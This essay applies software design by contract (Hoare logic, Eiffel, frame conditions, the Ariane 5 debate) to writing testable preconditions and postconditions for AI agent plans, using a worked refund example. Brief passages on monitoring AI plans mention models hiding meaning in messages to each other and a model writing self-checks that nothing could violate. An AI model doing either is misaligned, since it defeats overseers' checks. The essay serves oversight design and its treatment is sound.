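# Design by contract as a template for checkable annotations on AI plans

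## What a software contract is and what it offers a plan

Design by contract is a method of writing software in which the programmer states, for each routine (a named piece of a program that other pieces can call), what it needs before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. These conditions are written in the program, in a form the computer can test while the program runs. Bertrand Meyer's *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992) explains the method through Eiffel, the programming language he built around it. His aim was reliability, by which he meant roughly software without bugs.

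Some AI systems now write plans and carry them out, taking actions such as looking up a record, moving money or sending a message. Each action needs certain things to be true beforehand and is supposed to make something true afterwards, but the plan often states neither. Contracts are one way to write these conditions down so that a machine can test them.

For example, a shop might use such a system to handle complaints. A customer paid €120 for order 1182. The shop has already refunded €30 and owes her another €40. The plan has three steps: read the order, refund €40, and email the customer. If the plan succeeds, the refunded total rises from €30 to €70 and the shop keeps €50.

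### Hoare's triple

The logic behind contracts is older than Eiffel. Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, starts its history with a 1949 article by Alan Turing and a 1967 article by Robert Floyd. The third article on his list, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), gave the field its notation. Hoare set out to make it possible to deduce a program's results from its text, as one deduces a theorem in geometry.

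His basic unit is a triple, which textbooks now write {P} C {Q}. P and Q are conditions and C is a piece of program. The triple means: if P is true before C starts, then Q will be true when C finishes. (Hoare himself wrote P {Q} R, with Q for the program, which can confuse anyone who goes back to the original.) For the refund, with ":=" meaning "takes the new value", the triple is:

{refunded = 30} refunded := refunded + 40 {refunded = 70}

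This is a conditional claim. If the shop had already refunded €35, the triple would still be true but would give no information about the outcome.

Hoare gave a single rule for checking whether a triple about an assignment is true, and it works backwards. You take the condition you want afterwards and replace each occurrence of the variable with the assigned expression. The result is the condition that must hold beforehand. Here the wanted condition is refunded = 70. Replacing "refunded" with "refunded + 40" gives refunded + 40 = 70, so refunded must be 30 at the start. The same rule works for looser conditions. If the shop only needs to avoid returning more than the €120 the customer paid, then refunded ≤ 120 must hold afterwards. That means refunded + 40 ≤ 120 must hold beforehand, so the refund is safe whenever the shop has returned €80 or less.

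Two further rules let these small results combine. Under the rules of consequence, a program that guarantees a condition also guarantees anything that follows from it, so a step that ends with refunded = 70 also ends with refunded ≤ 120. Under the rule of composition, two pieces of a program work in sequence if the first ends in exactly the condition the second needs to start. We can apply this to a refund that runs twice. The first run takes the total from 30 to 70, and the second takes it from 70 to 110. Both conditions are reasonable requirements for a refund, but only refunded = 70 catches the double payment, because 110 still satisfies refunded ≤ 120.

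Hoare described several limits of the system. A triple guarantees a result only if the program finishes, so it does not rule out a program that hangs. The rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects. Hoare listed files, input and output, and parallel execution among the topics he had not covered, but he did not expect great difficulty with them as long as the programming language stayed simple. That expectation was reasonable for a variable inside one program, but it does not extend to a payment at somebody else's bank.

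### Duties on both sides

Meyer made one party responsible for each of Hoare's conditions. His example is a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's duty benefits the other. The client gets a delivery, and the courier need not handle parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. Meyer also added a rule called No Hidden Clauses, which says that if the contract is complete, a client who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result, and the courier cannot impose further ones.

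In Eiffel the contract of a routine looks like this. The example records refunds on an order:

```
class ORDER
feature
    paid: INTEGER         -- euros received from the customer
    refunded: INTEGER     -- euros sent back so far

    refund (amount: INTEGER)
            -- Record a refund of `amount' euros.
        require
            amount > 0
            amount <= paid - refunded
        do
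            refunded := refunded + amount
        ensure
            refunded = old refunded + amount
        end

invariant
    refunded >= 0
    refunded <= paid
end
```

The lines under `require` are the precondition, and those under `ensure` are the postcondition. Each line is a clause, a condition that is either true or false. The word `old` refers to a variable's value when the routine started, which the postcondition needs to express a change. Meyer used it the same way in his example of a routine that adds a child to a tree node and must increase the node's child count by one. The lines under `invariant` apply to the whole class. They must be true once an order exists, and every routine that outside code can call must leave them true if they were true when it started. They may be temporarily false while a routine is running.

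With the values of order 1182, the precondition asks whether 40 is at most 120 − 30 = 90, which it is. After the routine has run, the postcondition compares 70 with 30 + 40, and the invariant compares 70 with 120. (The postcondition leaves open whether the routine also altered `paid`. A clause that rules out such changes is a frame condition.)

The caller must satisfy the precondition and the routine must satisfy the postcondition, so when a check finds one of them false, programmers know where to look. Meyer states without qualification that a false precondition is a bug in the caller and a false postcondition is a bug in the routine. If some part of the shop's software calls `refund` with an amount of 400, the bug is in that part, and `refund` need not do anything sensible. If the call met the precondition and the total ends at 75, the bug is in `refund`.

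This division also removes work. Programming textbooks of the time recommended defensive programming, where every routine checks everything in case its caller has not. Meyer thought that this made programs longer and so created more places for bugs. His rule was that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an ordinary "if" inside the routine, never in both. The caller must *guarantee* the precondition but need not always test it, because an earlier call has often established it already. If the postcondition of the first call implies the precondition of the second, a test between them is redundant. Awkward but expected situations, such as a customer requesting a refund on an order that has already been fully refunded, belong in ordinary branches of the program rather than in contracts.

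All this assumes that somebody has written the right clauses. Eiffel treats a missing precondition or postcondition as the clause "True", which every state satisfies, so a routine without a contract never violates one.

### Judging one run or all of them

A clause can be checked at runtime or proved. In a runtime check, the computer evaluates the clause on the current values when the program reaches it. In a proof, a person or a program uses rules like Hoare's to show from the text of the routine that the clause will hold on every run that meets the precondition.

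Suppose a programmer wrote the body of `refund` as `refunded := refunded + 40`, forgetting the argument. Every runtime check passes as long as every refund is €40, but the first €25 refund causes a violation. An attempted proof would have failed earlier, because Hoare's assignment rule turns the postcondition into refunded + 40 = old refunded + amount. At the start of the routine, this simplifies to amount = 40, which the precondition doesn't guarantee.

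So a proof covers more than a runtime check, but it depends on more assumptions. Hoare noted that a proof holds only if the implementation of the language conforms to the rules used in the proof. He also admitted that proving programs would be difficult even for very good programmers, and perhaps possible only for simple designs. A runtime check tests the actual values, whatever produced them. Meyer described it as a way to call the developer's bluff, since it compares what the software does with what its author believes it does. He insisted that any function used in a clause not change the program's state, so that the check doesn't disturb what it measures.

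The same clause can serve both purposes. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) list runtime checking, automated testing and static verification (checking the program text without running it) among the uses of contracts. They also point out that anyone who can write a true-or-false expression can write a contract. They followed 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions and found that the contracts changed much less often than the code meant to fulfil them. They chose projects that already used contracts, so the finding doesn't show whether most programmers would write them. It does suggest that a program's purpose can stay the same while its implementation changes, which is encouraging for AI plans, where the way a step gets done may change from one run to the next.

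### Plans, and why someone would want to test them

A plan step is one action, usually a call to a tool with given arguments. A tool is a piece of software that the AI system can call, such as a database query or a payment service. The executor is the program or language-model agent that carries out the steps, and whatever a tool returns to it is the tool result. The refund plan might look like this:

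1. `read_order(order: 1182)`
2. `refund(order: 1182, amount: 40)`
3. `send_email(order: 1182, text: "We have refunded €40.")`

The plan shows what the executor will do, but it omits the assumption that the shop has returned exactly €30 so far, the total of €70 that should result, and the fact that the email will be untrue if the second step fails.

A single system that makes a plan and immediately acts on it could perhaps do without these things. They matter more when different parties make, judge and carry out the plan. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, has argued for separating these roles on safety grounds. His *Notes on AI for Complex, Consequential Problems* describes an "open agency", in which generative models produce many competing proposals, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the proposals. Task-oriented agents then carry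 out the chosen plan in small increments, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this with the unitary agent described in much of the older writing on AI risk, which plans internally and possibly in secret. In his follow-up, *Role Architectures*, humans choose among the plans, and AI systems help them with evaluation and explanation.

In this arrangement, the plan has to pass from one role to another, so it must exist outside the model that made it. Drexler observes that the components that execute a plan must be able to interpret its description as actions, and that perhaps humans can too, with caveats. He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

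One reader objected that AI systems which talk to each other in human language will start to encode things in it that humans cannot see. Drexler conceded that putting a message in human language does not ensure that humans can interpret it, and he would even accept opaque communication among the models that develop a proposal. But he argued that a plan of action has a basic interpretability because it calls for concrete actions.

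`refund(order: 1182, amount: 40)` is easy to read as an action, but a critic who has to approve it also needs to know what the planner assumed, and a monitor who has to assess it afterwards needs to know what should have changed. A prose explanation could supply both, but a human or model would have to judge whether it fits the facts on every run. Checking a clause such as `refunded = 70` takes only the current value and a comparison.

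The step from Drexler's roles to testable clauses is an inference, since he does not propose software contracts for this job, but two features of his design make it a natural one. First, he stresses that equally capable models, or even a single model, could fill all the roles. If the same model writes the plan and reviews it, it may well make the same mistake twice, and comparing two numbers is at least a different kind of check. Second, he wants the arrangement to tolerate models that, in the words of *Role Architectures*, "(only) usually do approximately what we want". His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the more general claim that the structure of tasks and oversight can make a system trustworthy without a guarantee that every component is reliable. A postcondition suits that view because it tests the result of a step without assuming good judgment in whoever carried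 it out. The test is only as good as the clause, though, and a model that writes its own clauses can write ones that nothing could violate.

### What carries over and what does not

Most parts of a contract have an obvious counterpart in a plan:

| In software | In a plan | For order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Tool, or the plan step that calls it | The refund tool; step 2 |
| Precondition | Premise that the step relies on | refunded = 30 |
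| Postcondition | Effect that the step promises | refunded = 70 |
| Old value | Value saved before the step | 30 |
| Invariant | Condition that holds before and after every step | refunded ≤ 120 |
| Violation | Runtime check that finds a clause false | After step 2 the total is 110 |

The invariant needs a small adjustment to work in a plan. Meyer considered invariants inconceivable outside object-oriented programming because they describe an object that many routines share. A plan has no class, but the invariant can describe the state its steps share, in this case the state of the order.

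The table omits the caller because it has no single counterpart. The executor is party to two contracts. It is the tool's caller, so it must satisfy the tool's precondition, but it also acts as the routine for the plan, so it must satisfy the step's postcondition. If it garbles the amount and asks for €400, it violates the tool's precondition, since only €90 remains, and is at fault. If it asks for €45, the tool's precondition holds because 45 is less than 90, and the tool's postcondition holds because the total rises by exactly the amount requested, to €75. Only the plan step's contract, which promises a total of €70, is violated. A plan that relied only on its tools' contracts would therefore not detect this error.

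The greatest difference is the executor. Hoare started from the idea that one can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text. That is true of `refund` in Eiffel, because the code fixes what the routine does. A language-model agent usually samples its outputs at random, so the same plan may lead to the right call on one run and two calls on the next. Even without the randomness, nobody has rules for inferring such a model's next tool call from its internals, as Hoare's rules allow one to infer the result of an assignment. Proof may still be useful for the tools, since *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI models will increasingly write code together with proofs of it. But a proof about the refund tool does not cover the executor that decides when to call it and with what amount.

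Meyer saw runtime checks mainly as a debugging aid. A violation reveals a mistake in the code, someone corrects it, and once people trust the library enough, they may no longer need to check its postconditions. But when an executor's behaviour varies, there may be no faulty line to correct. A hundred successful runs are evidence that the next will succeed but don't guarantee it, so the checks have to stay on.

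Contracts can still apply when the caller's author doesn't know what code will do the work. In Eiffel, a call written for one class may run a newer version of the routine from a descendant class that the caller's author has never heard of. Meyer compared this to subcontracting. The subcontractor may ask for less than the original contract or deliver more, but it may not strengthen the precondition or weaken the postcondition. The same terms can apply to an executor that carries out a plan step in a way the plan's author didn't foresee. The executor meets the contract if it needs only what the step's precondition grants and leaves the postcondition true.

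The other difference is that the Eiffel routine changes a variable in its own program, whereas the refund tool changes records at a payment provider, and other people can change those records too. Meyer discussed a version of this problem in parallel computing. One process checks that a queue has room and then adds an item, but another process fills the queue between the check and the insertion. The first process did everything the contract required, but the precondition was still false when its call arrived.

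The same thing can happen with order 1182. The executor reads the order and finds that €30 has been refunded. A minute later, an employee grants the customer another €60. Refunds now total €90, leaving only €30 of her payment, but the executor asks the tool to refund €40. Under Meyer's rule, the false precondition is a bug in the caller, but it would be hard to say what the caller did wrong. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different meaning when several processors act on the same object, and left the question to ongoing work on concurrent programming. A plan that works on a payment provider's records is in that situation from its first step.

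## Writing down what a plan step relies on

The refund step in the plan for order 1182 still lacks a precondition. To write one, someone has to list the step's assumptions, turn each into a test the executor can evaluate, and name who must make each assumption true.

### From premises to tests

The writer of a plan can easily leave out a premise they take for granted, so a checklist of common failures helps. *Prefix Executability* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that use tools, has one for rejecting bad plans before any step runs. The checklist requires each tool to exist and accept the arguments in the call. Every value must come from the user's request, the initial state or an earlier step, and the plan must collect information before using it. If a tool needs prior authorisation, an earlier update or an existing object, the plan must provide for that first. Each change must also fit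 the current state and the changes made by earlier steps.

Applied to the refund, the checklist shows that step 2 takes its order number from the complaint and depends on amounts that step 1 reads. It cannot supply the shop's own rules, such as never returning more than the customer paid. Someone who knows the shop has to add those. The result might look like this:

| Premise | Test before step 2 | Who must make it true |
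|---|---|---|
| The amount is above zero | `40 > 0` | The planner, who chose the amount |
| The shop still holds at least that much of her payment | `40 <= order.paid - order.refunded` | The planner, using the figures from step 1 |
| The order exists | `order_exists(1182)` | Whoever supplied the order number |
| The account that will receive the money is open | `account.status == "open"` | The customer or her bank |

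The first two tests come from the precondition of the Eiffel routine, and order 1182 passes both.

A test can use only what the executor can find out before the step starts. Seghir and Kroening (2013), who derive preconditions automatically, set the same limit for programs by letting a precondition mention only the elements visible where the procedure begins. Step 2 relies on the premise "The payment provider will accept the refund", but nobody can test that in advance. The executor can instead test "The account is open", which covers part of the premise.

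The source of the test's values also matters. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), preconditions are small pieces of Python such as `is_authenticated(scope="github:write")`. They query the system's authoritative state and ignore free text, so nobody can get past them by rewording a request. If the refund test relied on the executor's own summary of the order, an executor that wrongly recorded €30 as €0 would pass. The paper also gives a weaker precondition, `has_prior_tool_output("search_")`, which checks that a search returned something but not that it returned the right thing.

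"The order exists" has a similar weakness. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes running a tool call only if each thing it must act on has a matching concrete record. This stops a model from putting an unresolved name or account into a call. But the formal condition compares only types, so if the tool needs an order, any resolved order satisfies it. An executor that swapped two digits and found order 1128 would still meet the condition. The refund needs a further clause, `order.customer == complaint.customer`, to catch that mistake.

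The last column of the table can change the plan. A planner can choose a smaller amount, but no step in this plan can reopen a customer's bank account. The executor can only check whether the account is open, so the plan needs another route, perhaps store credit, in case it is closed. The refund tool could not choose that route because it has no information about what the shop is willing to offer. Meyer gave the example of a general-purpose stack, a structure from which programs remove the most recently added item. The stack has no information about what should happen when a program tries to remove an item from an empty one, so the caller has to decide.

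Meyer distinguished demanding routines, whose strong preconditions put the burden on the caller, from tolerant ones, which accept more cases and handle them internally. A tolerant refund tool might reduce any excessive amount to whatever is left. The caller would have less to check, but if an executor garbled €40 into €400, the tool would send the customer the remaining €90 and no check would fail. Meyer based the choice mainly on keeping the overall design simple, and he reported good experience with the demanding style in Eiffel's libraries. The risk that an executor will sometimes garble its arguments is another reason to prefer that style.

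One party can be responsible for making a clause true while another tests it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a baseline agent that often failed to log a verification before calling tools that change records. In one variant, the agent still has to do the verifying, but a gate outside the model blocks every such call and returns a request to verify until a verification has succeeded.

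### Too strong and too weak

A clause that is too strong rules out plans that would have worked. Suppose the refund tool required refunded = 0. Order 1182 would fail because €30 has already been refunded, even though the shop owes the customer €40 and €90 of her payment is left. A clause that is too weak allows plans that should be rejected. If the tool required only that the amount be no more than the €120 she paid, it would accept a further refund of €100, bringing the total to €130.

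The weak clause may have been good enough where someone first wrote it. In a shop that refunds each order at most once, no money has gone back before the refund, so comparing the amount with the price is enough. That check is no longer enough when a shop that gives partial refunds adopts the same tool.

Whether a clause is too strong also depends on what the step is for. The plan's own premise, refunded = 30, is stronger than safety requires, since the refund would be safe at any total up to €80. The planner arrived at €40 by assuming that the customer had already received €30, so if she has received €35, it is reasonable to stop and recalculate.

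Researchers who want a program to work out preconditions face the same choice. In *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) distinguish sufficient preconditions, which guarantee that the program is correct, from necessary ones, whose violation means that the program will always go wrong. They argue that the usual search for sufficient preconditions puts too large a burden on callers.

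Cousot and colleagues give the example of a loop that writes to each position of an array (a numbered list of values) and then to one position past its end, which is an error. But the loop may stop at random after any write. No property of the array can rule out the error, so the only sufficient precondition is "false", which rejects every call, including those that would have stopped in time. They instead infer the necessary precondition that the array must not be empty, because the first write to an empty array always fails.

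Plan steps often resemble that loop, because a test at the start can seldom guarantee success. The payment provider may be offline, or the executor may send the refund call twice. An executor that required a guarantee would never issue a refund. It can avoid this by blocking a step only when a necessary clause is false, but some of the steps it allows will still fail, and checks after the step have to detect those failures.

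### A premise that Ariane 5 inherited

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

Two identical units, each with its own computer, measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Each unit had a function that aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the ground crew could restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

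The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value no longer fitted. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

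The engineers had known that conversions could fail in this way and had found seven variables at risk. They protected only four because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no direct justification for this decision in the source code. It also found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The premise that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5, and the code did not state this premise for anyone to check against the new trajectory.

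### Whether a contract would have saved the rocket

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a "reuse specification error". They argued that the analysis behind the unprotected variable had been right for Ariane 4, but that it was unacceptable to reuse a module without a precise statement of what it required. They proposed a precondition for the conversion routine, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and thought contracts of this kind would probably have prevented the crash.

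The inquiry supports only part of this. The value could not exceed the limit on an Ariane 4 flight, but the Board found that the designers had not fully analysed or understood which values the variable might take after lift-off. It seems that nobody had properly established that the value would stay within the limit.

Jézéquel and Meyer described three ways the precondition could have helped. Runtime checks during testing might have caught the error. Checks could also have stayed on in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out. They relied most on human review, arguing that a competent quality team would have compared every call with the precondition and noticed at once that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

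Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight-control software since 1984, disputed all three in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*. For the review to succeed, he wrote, the developers would have had to write the clause, and write it correctly, although they considered the event improbable. The reviewers would have needed the right expertise, and they would have had to read the code and pick this clause out of a large number. They would also have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to work out the range of the horizontal bias, but the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification.

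He also found mistakes in the proposed clause. Jézéquel and Meyer described a conversion from a 64-bit integer, but the inquiry report, which Garlington quotes, describes one from a 64-bit floating-point number. Their routine also takes an integer as its input, so the conversion that failed would have happened before the computer reached the precondition. The clause also has no lower bound, although a value below −32,768 would not fit into 16 bits either. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that experts can write the wrong clause even when they know which failure it has to prevent.

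Testing with runtime checks would have had the same gap as the review, since Ariane 4 flight data would never have violated the clause. An integrated test with the real Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault even without a contract. The inquiry Board also concluded that a ground test of the unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the failure.

His objection to checks in flight is the hardest to answer. The computer did detect the problem, because the failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that interrupts a program's normal flow. The specification then required the unit to shut down. Its designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where a backup can take over, but here the backup ran the same software and had already stopped. A violated precondition would also have raised an exception, and Jézéquel and Meyer did not propose a safe response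 to it. The Board recommended that sensors continue to send their best estimates. The refund plan is easier to handle, since the shop can usually delay a payment while someone looks into it, but the executor still needs an instruction to do so.

Peter Ladkin reviewed the dispute in a 1998 note published at the University of Bielefeld. He considered Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's criticism broadly correct. The programmers had written the software to Ariane 4's requirements, and the range limit was missing from the requirements for Ariane 5. He therefore classified the accident as a requirements error, for which the most suitable remedy is a better requirements process, including integrated testing. His conclusion was still closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's than to Garlington's. He thought that stating assumptions about data ranges explicitly was good practice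 and that safety reviewers should examine those statements, although he admitted that a reviewer could still skim over them.

Jézéquel later collected comments on the article. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, agreed that the accident was a good example of why interfaces should state their requirements, but rejected the suggestion that writing the software in Eiffel would have prevented it. In a reply published with the comments, Jézéquel said that design by contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is weaker than "probably yes", and the evidence supports it much better.

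It also applies to the refund tool that moved from one shop to another. Writing down "this shop refunds each order at most once" helps only if someone compares it with the new shop's practice. A runtime check is easier here than the Ariane review would have been, because it only has to look up the current refund total for one order, while the Ariane reviewers would have had to calculate the range of a value from data they lacked.

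### Deriving premises from the action itself

All of this assumes that somebody writes the premises down. For coding agents (AI systems that edit and run software), a program can sometimes infer the premises from the action. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this and reports how often the premises were false.

They define a false premise as follows. For an action *a* in a state *s*, φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that the action assumes, and ψ(*p*, *s*) is the result of testing condition *p* in that state. The false premises are then

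H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false }.

If this set contains anything, they call the action a hallucinated tool call.

StateMirror intercepts each action before it runs and derives the conditions by parsing the command and any Python code it would execute. One agent proposed a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`, which assumes that a package called `dvc` is available and provides something called `DVC`. StateMirror inspected the real workspace without changing it and found the package but no `DVC` in it, so it reported the second condition as false. The conditions depend on the operation, so reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one generally requires only the folder. StateMirror omits a condition if it cannot work out a value from the text, and lets a condition pass if the check is inconclusive.

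Shan and colleagues looked for false premises in 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported bugs. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (about 8%) rested on a false premise. At least one such call occurred in 43.9% of all runs, 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful runs. More than 85% of these errors concerned files and folders or the names of Python packages and their contents. When an agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

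Failed runs made up four-fifths of the sample, which raises the overall proportion, and the runs come from a collection published in 2024, so the agents are old. The counting method lowers the proportion, because Shan and colleagues searched for calls that had produced an error and would have missed any false premise that didn't cause one.

StateMirror was tested on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agents. Human annotators had found false premises in 1,401 of them. StateMirror caught 1,011 of these and raised 64 false alarms among the other 1,107 actions. The best language-model judge in the comparison caught 749 and raised 330 false alarms. But the judges had only a description of the repository, whereas StateMirror could look at the files, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of looking than for the relative abilities of programs and models. Another baseline also shows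 the value of looking. It derived conditions from each action and reported them all as false without checking, which caught 1,371 of the actions with false premises but also flagged 995 of the others.

Shan and colleagues traced 288 of the 390 misses to the stage that lists the premises by extracting conditions from code, commands and files, and only 13 to the checks that test them. Many false alarms came from preconditions that were too strong, as when StateMirror required a file that the action itself or an earlier step would create. On successful runs from the earlier sample, the detector caught only 53% of the false premises, partly because more of them involved values that exist only while the code runs.

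The checks added a median delay of 1.50 milliseconds, and 95% took less than about 307 milliseconds, though the slowest took almost 12 seconds. The language-model judges typically took 14 to 18 seconds per action. The checks also used no tokens. In a live test on 385 tasks, StateMirror issued 50 warnings for 3,829 actions. In 46 of those cases, the action failed immediately, confirming the warning. In a separate comparison on 79 affected tasks, StateMirror blocked an action only when a necessary condition was false. This reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without the blocking.

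The checks saved effort but did not lead to more solved tasks. That is plausible for a coding agent, which can often read the error message and try again. A shop that has sent a customer too much money cannot undo it so easily, so preventing the bad call matters more there.

The refund is also harder to analyse in this way. A program could derive from `refund(order: 1182, amount: 40)` that the tool must accept these arguments and that the order must exist, but not the €90 limit, which comes from a shop rule and two figures in the shop's records. Those records can also change between the check and the payment, whereas a coding agent often has its workspace to itself. If the precondition omits the limit, an excessive refund may go through without an error message.

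## Writing down what a plan step promises to change

The executor can start the refund step once its preconditions hold. It then needs a postcondition to check whether the step worked. A first draft of this postcondition is often too weak, and one way to strengthen it is to list the wrong outcomes it would accept and add clauses that rule them out.

### From a confirmation number to a new total

The refund tool returns a confirmation number when it finishes, so a planner might promise only that the tool will return one. That promise would hold even if the executor refunded €4 instead of €40, refunded order 1128 instead of 1182, or sent the call twice. If the payment provider issues the number as soon as it receives a request, the promise would also hold for a refund the provider later rejected.

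Proof tools accept weak promises. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a verifier for Java that accepts the postcondition `true`, which holds whatever the program does. The verifier also accepted a language model's contract for a routine that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The contract specified the result for only some inputs and allowed any result for the rest.

A better promise for the refund names the figure that should change. The planner can write it as `refunded = old refunded + 40` or as `refunded = 70`. To check the first form, the executor has to save the old value before the first attempt at the step, because afterwards the order shows only the new total, and a value saved before a retry may already include a payment.

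If the old value is 30, the two clauses mean the same thing. They differ when somebody else has changed the total since step 1. Suppose an employee has refunded another €5, and the step raises the total from €35 to €75. The step added €40, so `refunded = old refunded + 40` holds, but `refunded = 70` fails, which shows that the customer has received more than the planner intended. Now suppose an employee has already paid the €40 by hand and the tool does nothing. The total is €70 before and after the step, so `refunded = 70` holds and the other clause fails. A plan can include both clauses to check the change the step makes as well as the final total.

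Neither clause covers the rest of the shop's records. For that, the step needs a frame condition, which says what it leaves unchanged, and the invariant that the refunded total stays between zero and the amount paid. The full promise might look like this:

```
step 2: refund(order: 1182, amount: 40)

save      old_refunded = order(1182).refunded          -- 30

ensure    order(1182).refunded = old_refunded + 40
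          order(1182).refunded = 70

modify    order(1182).refunded                         -- and nothing else

invariant 0 <= order(1182).refunded <= order(1182).paid
```

Each part catches an error that the others miss:

| Error | Order 1182 afterwards | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The executor asks for €45 | refunded 75, paid 120 | The `ensure` clauses |
| The tool also refunds €40 on order 1128 | refunded 70, paid 120 | The frame condition |
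| The tool also lowers `paid` by 40 | refunded 70, paid 80 | The frame condition |
| The planner writes €100 and promises a total of €130 | refunded 130, paid 120 | The invariant |

The change to `paid` is easy to overlook. A programmer might have made it thinking that `paid` should show what the shop still holds. The refund itself is correct and 70 is still below 80, but the next step that reads the order will calculate that the shop can return only €10 more, when the correct amount is €50.

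In the last row, the step does what it promised, but the promise is wrong. A tool that checked the amount only against the €120 she paid would have let the step start. The invariant catches the mistake because it comes from a shop rule and doesn't depend on the planner's arithmetic.

The other steps need promises too. Reading the order should return the figures in the record and change nothing. Sending the email should result in one new message to this customer and leave every order unchanged.

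### Saying that nothing else changed

The frame condition is the clause people most often leave out. Meyer gives the example of a bank account in *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017). A programmer writing a deposit routine will naturally state that the new balance is the old balance plus the deposit. It is much less natural to add that the owner's name, the account number and everybody else's balance stay the same.

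Writing all this out would also take a very long time. *AutoFrame* (2018), a paper on inferring frame conditions, quotes John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who pointed out in 1969 that with *n* actions and *m* properties, one might have to write *mn* conditions. A shop with 10,000 orders and two figures for each has 20,000 properties, so three plan steps could need up to 60,000 conditions. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter attribute the problem to the usual style of preconditions and postconditions, which provides no way to state that a procedure changes only what its specification says it changes.

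Specification languages solve this by listing what may change. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), shows why the list is necessary. A program sets two counters to zero and calls `increment1`, whose postcondition says that the first counter goes up by one. The tool can prove that the first counter is now 1, but it can't prove that the second is still 0, because the contract of `increment1` doesn't mention the second counter. The remedy is one extra line:

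```
requires   counter1 < Integer.MAX_VALUE;
assignable counter1;
ensures    counter1 == 1 + \old(counter1);
```

The `assignable` clause allows the method to write to `counter1` and to no other storage that existed before the call. Writing to other existing storage is forbidden even if the value stays the same, so the tool can check the rule without knowing the values. A method that changes nothing, like the step that reads the order, gets `assignable \nothing`. Other languages have the same clause under names such as `modifies` and `assigns`.

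The languages differ in what they assume when the author forgets the clause. In JML, a missing clause means `assignable \everything`, so a caller can rely on almost nothing after the call. In *Specifying Reusable Components*, Polikarpova, Furia and Meyer (2010) chose the opposite default for their Eiffel contracts, so anything the postcondition doesn't mention must stay the same. That default seems better for a plan. If the planner omits the fact that the refund tool also updates the last-modified date, somebody gets a false alarm to look into. Under JML's default, the tool could alter any order in the shop without violating the contract.

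Checking a frame condition is harder in a plan than in Java. OpenJML can find every place where a method writes by analyzing its code, but an executor usually can't see the refund tool's code, so it has to compare the records before and after the step. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test AI agents on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It takes snapshots of the whole environment at the start and end, and compares the difference with the change the task should have produced. This also reveals side effects, such as an agent deleting an unrelated file.

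The comparison works because each agent has an isolated environment. In a real shop, other customers place orders while the refund runs, and each order would look like a side effect of the refund. The executor could compare only records that nobody else should touch during the step, such as the customer's other orders, or it could ask for a log that shows who made each change. Either option would weaken the promise that nothing else changed, but the weaker promise could be checked.

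Language models that write contracts also neglect frame conditions. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) found in *AutoFraming* that existing generators concentrate on what a function achieves and are judged mainly by whether a proof succeeds. In their example, a C function adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum at a place the caller chooses. An earlier generator wrote a contract that allowed only that place to change, and the proof succeeded. But the caller can choose the list's second position. With the list 3, 5, the function first copies the 3 there, overwriting the 5, then adds 3 again and stores 6 instead of 8. The contract did not require the chosen place to be separate from the list's second position.

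A plan that moves store credit from one order to another also assumes that the two orders are different if it never checks their numbers. Zhou and colleagues' tool, which analyses the code before asking a model to write the contract, produced error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems. They report a 179% improvement over the best earlier method, which means that method succeeded on only about a third of the functions.

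### What stronger promises found in Eiffel's library

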